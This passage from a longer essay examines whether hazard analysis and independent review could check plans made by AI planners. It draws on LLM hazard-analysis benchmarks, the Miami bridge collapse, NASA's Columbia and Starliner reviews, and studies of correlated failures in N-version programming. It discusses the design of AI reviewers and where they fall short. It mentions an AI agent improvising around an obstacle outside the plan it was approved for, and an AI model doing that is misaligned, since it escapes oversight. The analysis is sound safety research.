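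The point about start-up and shutdown is plausible and fits what Rushton and colleagues saw offshore. The broader claim deserves more caution, because the consultancy sells HAZOPs and because "done well" makes the claim hard to refute, since anyone can blame a missed accident on a badly done study. It is also an odd defence, because if the accidents that occur are already in the report, the analysts found the hazard and the accident happened anyway.

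### Can an incomplete analysis still prevent accidents?

A hazard analysis can be useful even if it is incomplete. Suppose a team finds the hazards responsible for 60% of the expected harm, and the company properly fixes hazards that account for half of that share. The analysis has then prevented 30% of the expected harm, even if it missed hundreds of minor hazards. Its value depends on how much harm the hazards it found would have caused and whether anyone acts on them.

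The evidence that this happens is mostly anecdotal. One example is the Clyde platform's deeper liquid seal. A more recent one is a pilot study at Google. Mylius (2025) cites it in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* to support applying STPA to frontier AI systems, which researchers have begun to do. Two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in the company's services. According to Google, doing the analysis at the start "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents".

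That would be an excellent result for less than one person-year of work. But it is a judgement about incidents that had already happened, and hindsight makes it easier to see that an analysis covers them. A stronger test would compare failures before and after an analysis, or between similar units with and without one. Färlin‐Helin and colleagues note that FMEA studies usually recommend corrective actions but rarely report a reduction in failures.

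This defence is also harder to apply to AI plans because, in engineering, hazard analysts review designs that the designers have already tried to make safe. Suppose the designers deal with 80% of the serious hazards and the analysts catch 60% of the rest. Then 8% get through. If the designers make no attempt to foresee harm and the analysts still catch 60%, 40% get through, which is five times as many. The second case is closer to the proposal for an AI planner that leaves its reviewer to consider the consequences.

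Step 1 therefore seems true in a modest form. Analysts find real hazards that others have not listed, and this probably prevents some accidents. But the hospital results and the reports from process plants give little reason to believe that one ordinary hazard analysis would be safe to rely on as the only check on a plan.

### Language models as hazard analysts

The reviewer in the proposal might be an AI, so an AI's performance matters more here than a human committee's. Attempts to automate HAZOP go back to the late 1980s, long before language models. Pasman and Rogers describe a series of programs that used hand-written rules and diagrams of cause and effect. The developers of one program, HAZID, reported that roughly 10–30% of the scenarios it identified were correct and useful. Other developers claimed much better results, but nobody had compared all the programs on the same plant.

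In an early test of a language model in 2023, Diemert and Weber found that 64% of the responses contained useful information, according to Siddique. He also cites a later test by Charalampidou and colleagues, in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT-4 proposed for an STPA.

These figures measure *precision*, the share of a model's entries that are good. A reviewer also needs *recall*, the share of the real hazards that it lists. A model that listed only one obvious hazard would have perfect precision but be almost useless.

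Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, a Llama model and a Gemini model the same piping and instrumentation diagram and the same prompt. They had each model produce complete HAZOP worksheets and compared these with a worksheet prepared by experts.

The models' worksheets scored above 86% for similarity to the experts' worksheet, but when the researchers assessed whether the scenarios made sense, only 19–37% were valid. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even if 37% of those were valid, an engineer would have to read all 34 to find the 13 or so valid ones. The models mostly suggested procedures as safeguards, with too few other kinds of protection.

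The gap between the two scores is the most useful result. HAZOP worksheets are full of standard phrases about closed valves and high pressure, so a model can closely imitate one without understanding the plant. Alexander (2026) argues in *Managing the risks of genAI through a safety-critical lens* that the value of hazard analysis is the insight people gain while doing it, and that nobody can judge from the finished document how much they gained. If he is right, a reviewer's report on an AI plan is weak evidence that the review was good.

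The models in this test were already old when the paper came out, so the figures don't show the best that language models can do. The models were also given only the diagram, so they had to guess at any conditions it didn't show. Pasman and Rogers recall Trevor Kletz's warning that some serious hazards depend on such conditions, and that a team catches these hazards because one member happens to know about the conditions.

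*From “ChatGPT, list hazards” to reliable hazard identification* describes a tool in which a language model can look up safety documents and engineers check its work at fixed points. The model first turns a short account of the system being analysed into a description and a set of requirements, which engineers review before it proposes any hazards. In a small test on a manufacturing task shared by people and machines, the tool gave better results than an off-the-shelf model and took less expert effort than a traditional workshop, but its list of hazards was less complete than what experts produced on their own. Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025), in *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, also found weaknesses when ChatGPT and Gemini carried out STPA and another systems-based method without help.

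### Three thousand cases from the car industry

The largest test, *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), uses newer models and 3,000 cases from real car projects in which certified safety engineers had analysed what would happen if a car produced driving force nobody had asked for. Each case gives the speed, road, weather, visibility and other traffic. The model must describe the hazardous event, the hazard and the people at risk. It must then rate how often the situation arises, how severe the harm would be, and whether people could still control the situation and avoid harm.

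A table in ISO 26262, the industry's safety standard, converts those three ratings into a safety class, from A (the lightest special requirements) to D (the strictest). Cases below class A are labelled QM, for "quality management", because ordinary quality procedures are enough for them.

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Pro. They conclude that the models often write plausible accounts of hazards but are weak at rating them. The best macro-F1 score for the safety class was 0.261. Macro-F1 runs from 0 to 1 and gives each class equal weight, however rare.

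The models quite often made the dangerous error of rating a hazard too low. When given three worked examples, they labelled as QM 14.9% of the cases that engineers had put in classes A to C. That share rose to 41.0% when the researchers also asked them to set out their reasoning first. For class C, the highest in the data, it rose from 10.8% to 39.2%. A reviewer of AI plans that made this error would recognise a hazard and then let it through.

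The results for describing hazards are also worse than the paper's summary suggests. Another language model marked the descriptions against the engineers' versions. Most models scored close to 1 for naming the people at risk, but the best score for matching the engineers' account of the chain of causes leading to the event was 0.200. Some of the low scores may reflect a valid chain that differed from the engineers' version. However, it would be unwise to dismiss them, because the marks for the chain of causes correlated well with those of human experts in a sample of 180 outputs.

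Every SAFARI case also tells the model what has failed, so the test does not measure whether the model would have thought of that failure itself, which is the hardest part of the job. The engineers' ratings are a more reliable standard than the hospital study might suggest, because two reviewers agreed on about 90% of them before a senior engineer settled the rest. But those reviewers were checking existing analyses, and it is easier to agree on those than to produce matching analyses from scratch.

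### When each reading is acceptable

Language models may also miss compound deviations. Iqbal (2026), in *Benchmarking Large Language Models on Multi-Sensor Physical Hazard Assessment*, gave five models 60 scenarios based on sensor readings. When one reading exceeded its safety limit, the models almost always detected it. When several readings were high at once but each was just within its limit, the models consistently gave no precautionary warning.

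The comparison with HAZOP is suggestive, because a team that takes deviations one at a time also misses combinations. Iqbal's evidence is limited, however. One person designed the scenarios and decided which deserved a warning, and the models included GPT-4o and the small Llama 3.1 8B, both well behind the models in SAFARI. Warning every time several readings rise together would also produce false alarms in a plant where they normally rise together. The result is best read as a reason to test current models on combinations, because these five models would have scored nearly full marks on a test set of single faults.

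### Deciding whether two analyses agree

Running several models and comparing their lists might catch omissions, but someone has to decide when two entries describe the same hazard. The hospital researchers must have faced this problem too.

Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that uses language models for STPA in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*. The tool creates a blank entry for each way each command could be unsafe, and the model must fill in the entry or explain why it does not apply. With models from five companies, the tool listed between 45 and 183 unsafe control actions per system. An early version compared analyses by checking whether their labels were identical, and it reported 100% disagreement when two models had only given the same controllers different names.

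The researchers replaced this with a comparison of words. The tool divides the number of words that two entries share by the total number of distinct words in the two entries, ignoring common words such as "the", and treats the entries as a possible match if the result exceeds 0.4. This still misses paraphrases. "Pump fails to start" and "no ammonia delivered" may describe the same event at Washington's treatment works, but they share no important words. When the researchers used software that compares meanings, the measured agreement rose by 43–61 percentage points.

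A difference that large makes a repeatability figure hard to interpret unless the researchers explain how they matched the entries. The hospital groups' overlap of 17 failures might have been larger under a looser matching rule, but only a very loose rule would have made their lists agree. Even when two models agree, both may have missed the same hazard.

The blank entries are a strength because they would have forced someone to consider a missed dose. But the tool can only create entries for commands in its diagram of the system. If the model leaves a controller out of the diagram, the analysis can miss the hazard even when every entry is filled in.

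### Hazards that the model has not already read about

*From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 papers on language models in safety engineering. Studies that relied mainly on prompting repeatedly reported problems such as missed rare hazards and duplicate or generic entries. Of the papers reviewed, 26 proposed ideas or discussed risks without a full implementation.

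They also warn that researchers often use public examples, which may have been in the models' training data, as the Washington case probably was. Gangopadhyay and colleagues recommend testing models on private or newly built cases and comparing the results with an analysis by experts.

That would deal with memorised answers, but the experts' list may be incomplete too. If a model's analysis includes a hazard that the experts missed, a simple comparison with their list will count it as an error, so a model that is better than the experts could score worse.

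An older study suggests a way to avoid this problem. In *Evaluation of the validity of four hazard identification methods with event descriptions*, Suokas and Pyy judged HAZOP, FMEA and two other methods against real events. They collected descriptions of 51 incidents at seven Finnish process plants and added 18 from an accident data bank.

Researchers could test language models in a similar way, using accidents that happened after the models' training ended. They would give each model the drawings and procedures from before the accident and check whether its list of hazards included what happened. They would also need to include plans that people carried out without harm and limit the length of the list, because otherwise a model could avoid missing anything by predicting every conceivable disaster.

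## Who reviews, what they are shown and what they can stop

Step 2 of the argument is that hazard analysis works because the analysts are separate from the designers. HAZOP fits this description poorly, since normally only the team's leader is independent.

Rausand defines the leader's independence narrowly, as having no responsibility for the process or for running it. The leader sets the scope, picks the team, chairs the meetings and makes sure the team covers everything. The basic team for a process plant is a project engineer, a commissioning manager, a process engineer, an instrument or electrical engineer and a safety engineer. Most of these people have worked on the plant or will soon have to start it up.

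A team of outsiders would struggle to answer the questions it raises. In the refuelling example, an outsider could ask about reverse flow, but would need to know where the pipe runs and how high the tank sits to tell whether fuel would siphon back.

Project staff can also control what happens before and after the meetings. Rushton and colleagues found that in a large majority of the ten offshore companies they surveyed, the operating arm or the project engineer closed the study and its actions. Few companies gave that job to their safety specialists or had them verify the result. In some companies, the person running a project also decided whether a modification needed a HAZOP at all, which Rushton and colleagues considered undesirable. The survey is small and dates from the early 1990s, so it cannot show how common these arrangements are today.

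Other reviews exclude the designers. NASA's orbiter assessment did this. Florida's rule for unusual bridges does too, requiring an outside firm to verify the design with different software and its own methods.

### Three things called independence

People use the word "independent" for at least three arrangements.

*Independence of responsibility* means the reviewer did not produce the design and does not depend on its approval for pay, promotion or the next contract. *Independence of information* means the reviewer has their own data and makes their own calculations, instead of relying on what the designer chooses to show. *Independence of authority* means the reviewer can stop the work without the designer's agreement.

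A reviewer can have impartiality, data or power without having the other two. A retired engineer who reads the plans out of curiosity has no stake in them, but no test data or power either. A project manager has plenty of data and power, but also a strong interest in finishing on time. Even a reviewer with all three may make the same mistakes as the designer, because these qualities don't guarantee that their errors are statistically independent.

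IEC 61508, the international standard for electronic safety systems such as automatic shutdown controls, sets out how separate an assessor must be. An *independent person* takes no part in the work being assessed and has no direct responsibility for it. An *independent department* is separate from the departments that do the work, and an *independent organisation* also has its own management and other resources.

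| Consequence of a failure | Safety integrity level | Minimum independence of the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| Minor injury | 1 | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | 2 | Independent person or department |
| Several deaths | 3 | Independent department or organisation |
| Very many deaths | 4 | Independent organisation |

The severity of the possible consequences determines how independent the assessor must be for the early work, including the hazard analysis, and later for installation and use. For the design of the safety system, the required independence depends on the safety integrity level, which expresses how dependable the system has to be. If a system acts only occasionally, level 1 allows it to fail up to once in every ten times it is needed, and level 4 allows it to fail less than once in 10,000 times. Where the table gives two options, the more independent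 assessor is appropriate if the design is new or complex, or if the company has little experience with similar designs.

These levels mainly measure independence of responsibility. The standard also gives assessors access to the relevant people and information, but little authority. They recommend acceptance, conditional acceptance or rejection, and someone else decides.

### A separate firm, hired by the designer

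A bridge collapse in Miami, though outside the scope of IEC 61508, shows how little a separate organisation can guarantee. On 15 March 2018 an unfinished footbridge at Florida International University fell onto a busy road, killing a worker and five people in vehicles. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, traced the collapse to calculation errors by the designer, FIGG Bridge Engineers, in its report *Pedestrian Bridge Collapse Over SW 8th Street* (2019). The joint at the north end, where two members of the concrete truss met the deck, had much too little steel to stop it from sliding.

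An independent peer review had taken place. FIGG first planned to have another of its offices check the design, but in June 2016 the Florida Department of Transportation (FDOT) told FIGG that it needed a separate firm. FIGG had not included this in its price. Three firms bid $110,000, $85,000 and $63,000. The highest bidder, Louis Berger, warned FIGG that its quote was for a very thorough review and that a lower fee might buy a less thorough one. The next day FIGG wrote that the scope was unchanged but the fee was now $61,000. Louis Berger accepted and cut its schedule from ten weeks to seven.

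Louis Berger built its own computer model of the bridge, in different software. But it modelled the finished bridge as a single structure and looked at the forces within the members. It did not analyse the joints, one of which failed, or the stages of construction, during which the bridge fell.

The reviewing engineer told investigators that he had suggested analysing the joints, but that he and the designer had not agreed on the budget and time to do it. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reduced the scope in the contract. Louis Berger nevertheless signed letters certifying that the plans met state and federal requirements.

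Money and time probably mattered at least as much as skill. If the engineer's account is right, he knew where to look. He gave that account after the collapse, when he had good reason to blame the budget, but NTSB also writes that the original $110,000 bid included the joints. Incompetence may still have played a part. In 2013 FDOT had turned down Louis Berger's application for approval to work on complex concrete bridges, although an error on FDOT's website later listed the firm as approved.

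Louis Berger had its own model, which gave it independent information about the parts it examined. It also had a kind of veto, since the final plans needed its signature. It was weak on independence of responsibility, because the designer whose work it was checking had chosen it and set its fee and deadline. The designer's control limited what Louis Berger examined, but there is no sign that Louis Berger found a defect and kept quiet about it.

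Cracks had appeared at the joint in February, and they grew much worse after the span was in place, eventually becoming more than 40 times wider than engineers usually accept. On the morning of the collapse, FIGG presented a plan to retighten steel rods inside the diagonal member that met the deck at that joint. According to the NTSB, FIGG's failure to get an independent review of this plan contributed to the collapse.

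A reviewer could have started with simple trigonometry. The rods sloped at about 32 degrees to the deck, so tightening them would push the joint sideways about 1.6 times as hard as it pressed the joint down (1/tan 32° ≈ 1.6). A sideways push was already making the joint fail. A design change would have required a peer review, but FIGG argued that retightening was not one because it would only return the bridge to an earlier condition. The span fell just after the crew retightened the rods.

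Nobody had closed the road, though FDOT had the power to do so. The consultant supervising construction (Bolton, Perez) could also have closed it together with FDOT and the university. All three had people at that morning's meeting. NTSB later recommended that FDOT's agreements require the parties to close both the bridge and the road as soon as structural cracks appear. That would help with a common weakness of shared authority, that each party can wait for another to act.

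### What NASA's safety staff could not do

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board concluded in its *Report Volume I* (2003) that NASA's organisation and culture had as much to do with the accident as the foam.

During Columbia's flight, a team of engineers assessing the damage asked for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, but programme managers refused. The team then had to prove that the shuttle was in danger without the pictures that might have shown it. The Board thought the burden of proof was the wrong way round, because people running a dangerous operation should have to show that it is safe.

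Without pictures, the engineers relied on a computer model of debris damage, although the foam was about 400 times larger than the objects the model was designed for. Their first briefing took 40 minutes, but it had shrunk to three minutes by the time it reached the managers in charge of the mission.

Safety staff attended these discussions but stayed largely silent. They formally belonged to a separate safety organisation but had little independence. The shuttle programme paid for most of their work, so its budget affected how much safety work they could do. They could not carry out detailed analyses of their own, and had to argue in meetings where programme staff almost always knew more. One official at the Johnson Space Center both advised the programme on safety and ran a pre-launch safety review for headquarters, so he was assessing his own activities.

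Earlier reviewers had told NASA much of this. After the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986, an official commission recommended a safety office with direct authority across the agency. NASA created the office but didn't give it that authority, and safety work still depended on the programmes for money. Congress's auditors criticised the funding in 1990, and in 1999 another review team found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough. These reviewers had no power over NASA. They described the problem accurately for well over a decade while NASA left most of it in place, which is a fairly good indication of what such reviewers can do.

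The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent Technical Engineering Authority that NASA headquarters would fund directly and that would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. As board member Stephen Turcotte said, quoted in Warwick's news report for FlightGlobal, "The programme should not be deciding its own margins." The authority would set technical standards, run the FMEA and hazard reporting systems, analyse hazards for the shuttle as a whole, and verify independently that each shuttle was ready to launch. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly, which mattered because the programme had seen foam strikes for 22 years and had come to treat them as a maintenance issue.

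The authority would also be the only body that could grant waivers, which are permissions to fly without meeting a requirement. NASA's list of critical items included 4,222 that could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew if they failed, and 3,233 of them (77%) had waivers. More than a third of these waivers had gone ten years without review. NASA's analysts had recorded these hazards, and the shuttle programme had then granted itself the waivers.

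The Board cites three organisations with good safety records to support its recommendation. One is Naval Reactors, which is responsible for the US Navy's nuclear propulsion and had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. Another is the Aerospace Corporation, which verifies Air Force launches from the first design requirements onwards. The Board credits this work with greatly reducing engineering errors and gives a failure rate of 2.9% for these launches, against 14.6% for commercial ones.

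These figures are encouraging, but the Board picked organisations that had succeeded. Air Force and commercial launches may also have differed in their rockets, budgets and payloads, so the two rates don't show how much the independent check contributed.

Naval Reactors is also an awkward example for anyone who wants a wholly separate reviewer. The Board stresses that the programme does not leave safety to an outside oversight body. The engineers who own the technical requirements are responsible for safety, and they have an equal voice with the managers who control cost and schedule. The Board also found fault with separation at NASA, where system safety engineers worked apart from mainstream engineering and had too little effect on design. The American military standard of 1980 contains the same complaint about FMEA. The Board wanted safety engineers to be independent of the programme's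 money and deadlines but close to the engineering.

More recently, NASA had authority over a spacecraft but too little information about it. NASA accepted Boeing's Starliner capsule and launched two astronauts in it in June 2024. The capsule lost manoeuvrability as it approached the International Space Station. SpaceQ's *Starliner report investigation reveals thruster flaws and schedule pressure* quotes the investigators' finding that NASA's "hands-off contract approach" had limited its insight into the capsule's development.

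NASA also had a stake in the result. In a statement NASA published in February 2026, its administrator, Jared Isaacman, said that the agency's desire to have two companies able to carry astronauts had influenced engineering decisions. The Space Review quotes him as saying that this advocacy "exceeded reasonable bounds". NASA did eventually use its authority, bringing Starliner home without the astronauts after gathering its own evidence from flight data and ground tests.

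### Knowledge and candour

A reviewer who works with the designer knows details such as why a valve is there, but may not want to delay a project on which the company will judge them both. An outsider can speak more freely but may know too little about the design to find its problems. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board worried that quality inspectors at the Kennedy Space Center were too close to the work they checked, because they worked inside the directorate that prepared the shuttles.

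Organisations can reduce this conflict, but doing so has drawbacks. In a HAZOP, an outsider leads the questioning, but insiders supply many of the answers. Naval Reactors rotates key headquarters staff through field posts, and its managers must critically examine any recommendation that nobody dissents from. The Aerospace Corporation spends enough to make its outsiders knowledgeable. It had about 2,200 technical staff and its own laboratories, far more resources than one engineering firm with seven weeks and $61,000.

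The two accidents support a weaker claim than step 2. In Miami, the reviewer apparently knew that somebody should analyse the joints. At NASA, the engineers who asked for pictures worked for the shuttle programme. In both cases, people already had doubts but lacked the time, evidence or power to pursue them. Separation seems to matter less for thinking of hazards than for protecting the search for them from people who want to get on with the job. However, investigators study only the reviews that failed, so we cannot tell from these cases how often an outside reviewer catches something the designers never considered.

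### What each kind of independence would mean for an AI reviewer

The HAZOP arrangement would be hard to copy for AI plans because it depends on designers who understand their design. Under the proposal, the planner has not worked out what its plan will do. It could explain what each step is for, but it couldn't tell the reviewer what would happen if, for example, fuel flowed backwards. The reviewer would have to know that already or find out from records and from people who know the site.

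For an AI reviewer, independence of responsibility would mean getting no reward for approving a plan. If a developer trains the reviewer on ratings from users who want their plans to go ahead, the reviewer will tend to learn to approve them. Rewarding rejections would be no better, since the reviewer could score well by rejecting everything. The developer should reward correct judgements, but that is difficult because nobody carries out a rejected plan, so nobody learns whether it would have done harm. The developer would need test plans with known faults, or simulations that it trusts.

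The Miami case also suggests that whoever wants the plan carried out should not choose the reviewer or decide how much computing time the reviewer gets. A team that can try several AI reviewers and keep the quickest is choosing its reviewer much as FIGG did.

The levels of independence in IEC 61508 are useful for deciding who controls an AI reviewer. A second copy of the planner with different instructions might count as an independent person, and a model that another company builds and runs might count as an independent organisation. However, the levels do not measure how differently two reviewers think.

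Independence of information would give the reviewer its own access to the facts. A reviewer that sees only the planner's summary is much like NASA's safety staff, who knew less than the people running the programme. For the Washington water plan, the reviewer would need the treatment records, the list of lead service lines and the tap water samples.

The reviewer would need some authority to get information independently, because some of the facts would not exist yet. Nobody could look up how old lead pipe would behave in the new water, so the reviewer would need the power to order a test, just as the engineers assessing Columbia needed the power to order pictures.

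Full independence of authority would give the reviewer a veto. The software that carries out plans could block any step that the reviewer had not approved. A reviewer that was unsure, or that had run out of time, would then stop the plan by default. The burden would be on showing that the plan is safe, as the Columbia board wanted.

The veto would also have to cover changes to an approved plan. The retightening in Miami was not part of the plans that Louis Berger had reviewed, and FIGG itself decided that the work did not need a review. An AI agent does something similar when it meets an obstacle halfway through an approved plan and improvises a way around it. The new step would have to go back to the reviewer, because the approval covered only the original plan.

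A false alarm does more harm when the reviewer has a veto than when it can only advise, because a veto stops useful work. Experiments should test whether binding review is worth that loss. Any workable system will also need a way to overrule a reviewer that is wrong, and each decision to do so is a waiver. If the team that wants the plan carried out can grant waivers itself, the veto will do little to restrain it. Somebody outside the team should have to approve each waiver, and waivers should expire unless that person renews them.

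## Why a second reviewer may make the same mistake

A reviewer with its own data and a veto still cannot stop a hazard it fails to notice. A second reviewer may notice it. If each misses one hazard in ten and their misses are independent, only one hazard in a hundred will get past both, but more will if the reviewers tend to miss the same ones.

The multiplication works only if the reviewers' errors are statistically independent, meaning that one reviewer's miss does not make the other's more likely. A separate employer and budget do not ensure this. Software engineers faced the same problem in the 1970s and 1980s, when some proposed making critical programs more reliable by having several teams write the same program separately. A computer would run all the versions and use the majority result. This technique, *N-version programming*, works best if the versions fail on different inputs,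 and researchers developed a theory and ran experiments to find out whether they do.

### Some hazards are harder to notice than others

*A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) gives the main theoretical result and illustrates it with coins. Suppose two coins each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% of the time under another. The conditions are equally likely, and both coins are always tossed under the same one. Each coin lands tails half the time overall, so if the tosses were independent, both would land tails 25% of the time. The true figure is 26%, the average of 0.4² and 0.6². Neither coin affects the other, but they land tails together slightly more often than independence predicts because they share the condition.

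For reviewers, the shared condition is the hazard. Let θ (theta) be the chance that a reviewer picked at random from some population misses a particular hazard. The population could be chemical engineers with ten years' experience, or reviewers built on one company's language models. θ is near 0 for an obvious hazard and near 1 for one that almost nobody would notice.

1. Take one hazard and pick two reviewers separately. The chance that both miss it is θ × θ, or θ².
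2. Average this over all the hazards. Writing E for the average, the share of hazards that both reviewers miss is E[θ²].
3. The variance, Var(θ), measures how much θ differs from one hazard to another. By definition, it is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or E[θ²] − E[θ]².
4. Rearranging gives E[θ²] = E[θ]² + Var(θ).

Multiplying the two reviewers' average chances of missing a hazard gives only the E[θ]² term. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every hazard is equally hard to notice. Two reviewers from the same population will therefore both miss the same hazard more often, on average, than multiplication predicts, even if they never speak to each other. Popov and Littlewood (2004) restate the result for programs in *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* and doubt that difficulty is ever equal in practice.

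The variance can be much larger than the term it adds to. Suppose reviewers miss 10% of hazards on average. If all hazards are equally hard, two reviewers both miss 1%. Suppose instead that each reviewer has a 90% chance of missing each hazard in the hardest tenth and about a 1.1% chance of missing each of the others. The average is still 10%, but two reviewers both miss about 8.1% (0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.011²), so the second catches less than a fifth of the hazards the first missed.

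| Number of reviewers | Missed by all, if hazards are equally hard | Missed by all, if a tenth are very hard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 8.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7.3% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.9% |

Two reviewers would together miss 1% of hazards if all hazards were equally hard to find, but it would take 22 reviewers to reach 1% if a tenth of the hazards were very hard to find. In the second case, a hazard that one reviewer has missed is probably one of the hard ones, so the next reviewer will miss it about 81% of the time.

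If θ is 1 for some hazard, adding reviewers from the same population won't help find it. If every water chemist available to Washington in 2000 relied on the standard theory of lead in pipes, for example, a hundred of them would all have missed the danger.

Eckhardt and Lee calculated the effect for software that takes a majority vote. In one example, the average version fails on 2 inputs in 10,000. Five versions voting together cut the failure rate by a factor of about 100, but would cut it by a factor of more than 100,000 if they failed independently. Eckhardt and Lee had to invent how much the inputs varied in difficulty, since nobody had measured it. But their warning that a low failure rate is no evidence of independence does not depend on those numbers, so two reviewers who rarely miss anything may still miss the same things.

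### Reviewers trained in different ways

The formula assumes that both reviewers come from the same population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended it to versions that teams develop by different methods. Call the two kinds of reviewer A and B, with miss chances θA and θB for each hazard. The share of hazards that both miss is then

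E[θA θB] = E[θA] E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The covariance, Cov, is positive if hazards that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B. It is negative if they tend to be easy for B, and then the pair misses fewer hazards than it would if their misses were independent. In the example above, where each reviewer misses 10% of hazards, the share that both miss depends heavily on how much the tenth that is hard for A overlaps with the tenth that is hard for B.

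| Overlap between the hard hazards | Missed by both |
|---|---|
| The same hazards are hard for A and B | 8.1% |
| Half of A's hard hazards are also hard for B | 4.2% |
| They overlap only as much as chance would produce | 1.0% |
| No hazard is hard for both | 0.2% |

Choosing reviewers with different blind spots can therefore help far more than adding reviewers of the same kind. Proposals that rely on diverse AI critics, such as Eric Drexler's, need an overlap near the bottom of this table. Popov and Littlewood think negative covariance is unlikely in practice, which seems right because some problems are hard for everyone.

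Even reviewers that use different methods can miss the same errors. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023) applies the model to neural networks that process images, and lists three conditions under which diverse design choices reduce joint failures. The choices must be logically unrelated, they must lead to failures for different reasons, and the methods must be equally good. The last condition matters because a weak reviewer may add less than another copy of a strong one, even if the weak reviewer uses a different method.

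The theory deals with people who write programs, while a reviewer looks for faults in someone else's work. *Modeling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) extends the theory to the search for faults in a single program. The same logic applies, so running one procedure twice gives less protection than it would if the two runs missed faults independently.

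Training can also make reviewers more alike. Popov and Littlewood note that when engineers test two versions of a program against each other, each version may become more reliable while the pair becomes less diverse. A developer could cause the same problem by retraining two AI reviewers on the same list of missed hazards. Each would improve, but the hazards they still missed would increasingly be the same ones.

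### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

The best-known test of independence is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, who later developed STPA. Knight and Leveson had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program for a simple anti-missile system. The program had to decide from radar readings whether to launch an interceptor. The researchers gave all the students the same specification, which they had improved after problems in an earlier study, and told them not to discuss the work with each other.

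Each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson used a different set for each program, so that the tests would not filter out the same faults from all of them. They then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its 241 outputs per case with those of a trusted reference program.

Individually, the programs were good. Six never failed, and the worst failed on just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if they had failed independently at their individual rates. In two of those cases, eight programs failed.

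In a million cases, one program from Virginia failed 2,297 times and one from Irvine failed 936 times. If their failures had been unrelated, both would have failed on the same case about twice, but this happened 325 times.

Some of the shared faults came from gaps in the students' mathematics. Four programs compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. In exact arithmetic this gives the same answer, but in borderline cases rounding can change it. When checking whether three points lay on a straight line, more than one student forgot that the angle between them could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Without copying each other, these students had reached the same tricky point in the problem with similar gaps in their knowledge, as the θ model would predict.

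Knight and Leveson suggest another explanation. Unusual mistakes may be easier to catch in testing, so that common misconceptions make up more of the faults that remain. If earlier checks remove the errors that only one party makes, a late reviewer will mostly face the errors that everyone makes, including the reviewer.

### The dispute over the experiment

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several of his former students attacked the study. They called it a casual classroom exercise that lacked the discipline of the method, and argued that rigorous development would have removed most of the faults. They also said 200 acceptance tests were far too few and their own experiments had given different results.

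In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that the programs in their experiment were more reliable than those in the critics' experiments that had published failure rates. They had deliberately kept the acceptance test short because it was part of the experiment, not of the software development. The critics had counted identical faults without testing whether failures were independent. Different faults can make programs fail on the same input, and Knight and Leveson had found many that did.

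Knight and Leveson have the stronger argument. Careful development would surely have removed some faults, but the critics offered no data showing that it would make the remaining failures independent. A NASA group later collected the same type of data from 20 programs it had developed more formally, and also found that the failures were not independent. David Eckhardt, of the Eckhardt and Lee result, led the group, which included John Kelly, one of the critics.

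Knight and Leveson also limited their claim to the one fairly small problem they had tested, and did not say that N-version programming was useless. Their figures show a large benefit. A single program failed on about 700 cases in a million on average, while groups of three that took a majority vote failed on about 40. But an engineer who assumed that the programs failed independently, and so multiplied their failure rates, would have claimed about one in a million.

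Fifteen years after the experiment, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) reviewed the research in *Modeling software design diversity* and found clear evidence that diversity gives some improvement over a single version, but no agreement on how much.

### The same experiment with AI programmers

Language models make the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) gave the anti-missile specification to coding agents, which are AI systems that write and correct programs. They used five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 versions, 48 of which passed the 200 acceptance tests.

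In a million random cases, two or more versions failed on the same case 429 times. If failures were independent, about 115 would be expected. Changing the tool or the language did not eliminate the shared failures. Of 146 pairs of faulty programs written in different languages, 81 failed on exactly the same cases.

Most of the shared failures came from one piece of geometry. The program had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points. If the points lie almost in a line, that circle is much larger than the smallest circle that would enclose them. Human programmers working on this problem had also tended to share faults in the geometry.

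Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend using several versions, because voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from protection against one bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures. Without that program, the average for a single version would have been about 173. Moreover, 27 of the 48 versions never failed, so anyone who could have identified one of them in advance would not have needed to vote.

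The result is probably not limited to this specification. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (2026) reports that combining programs written by language models can improve reliability, but that the benefit varies with the specification, the programming language and how the models generate the code. It also concludes that using language models does not eliminate correlated failures.

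### How often language models give the same wrong answer

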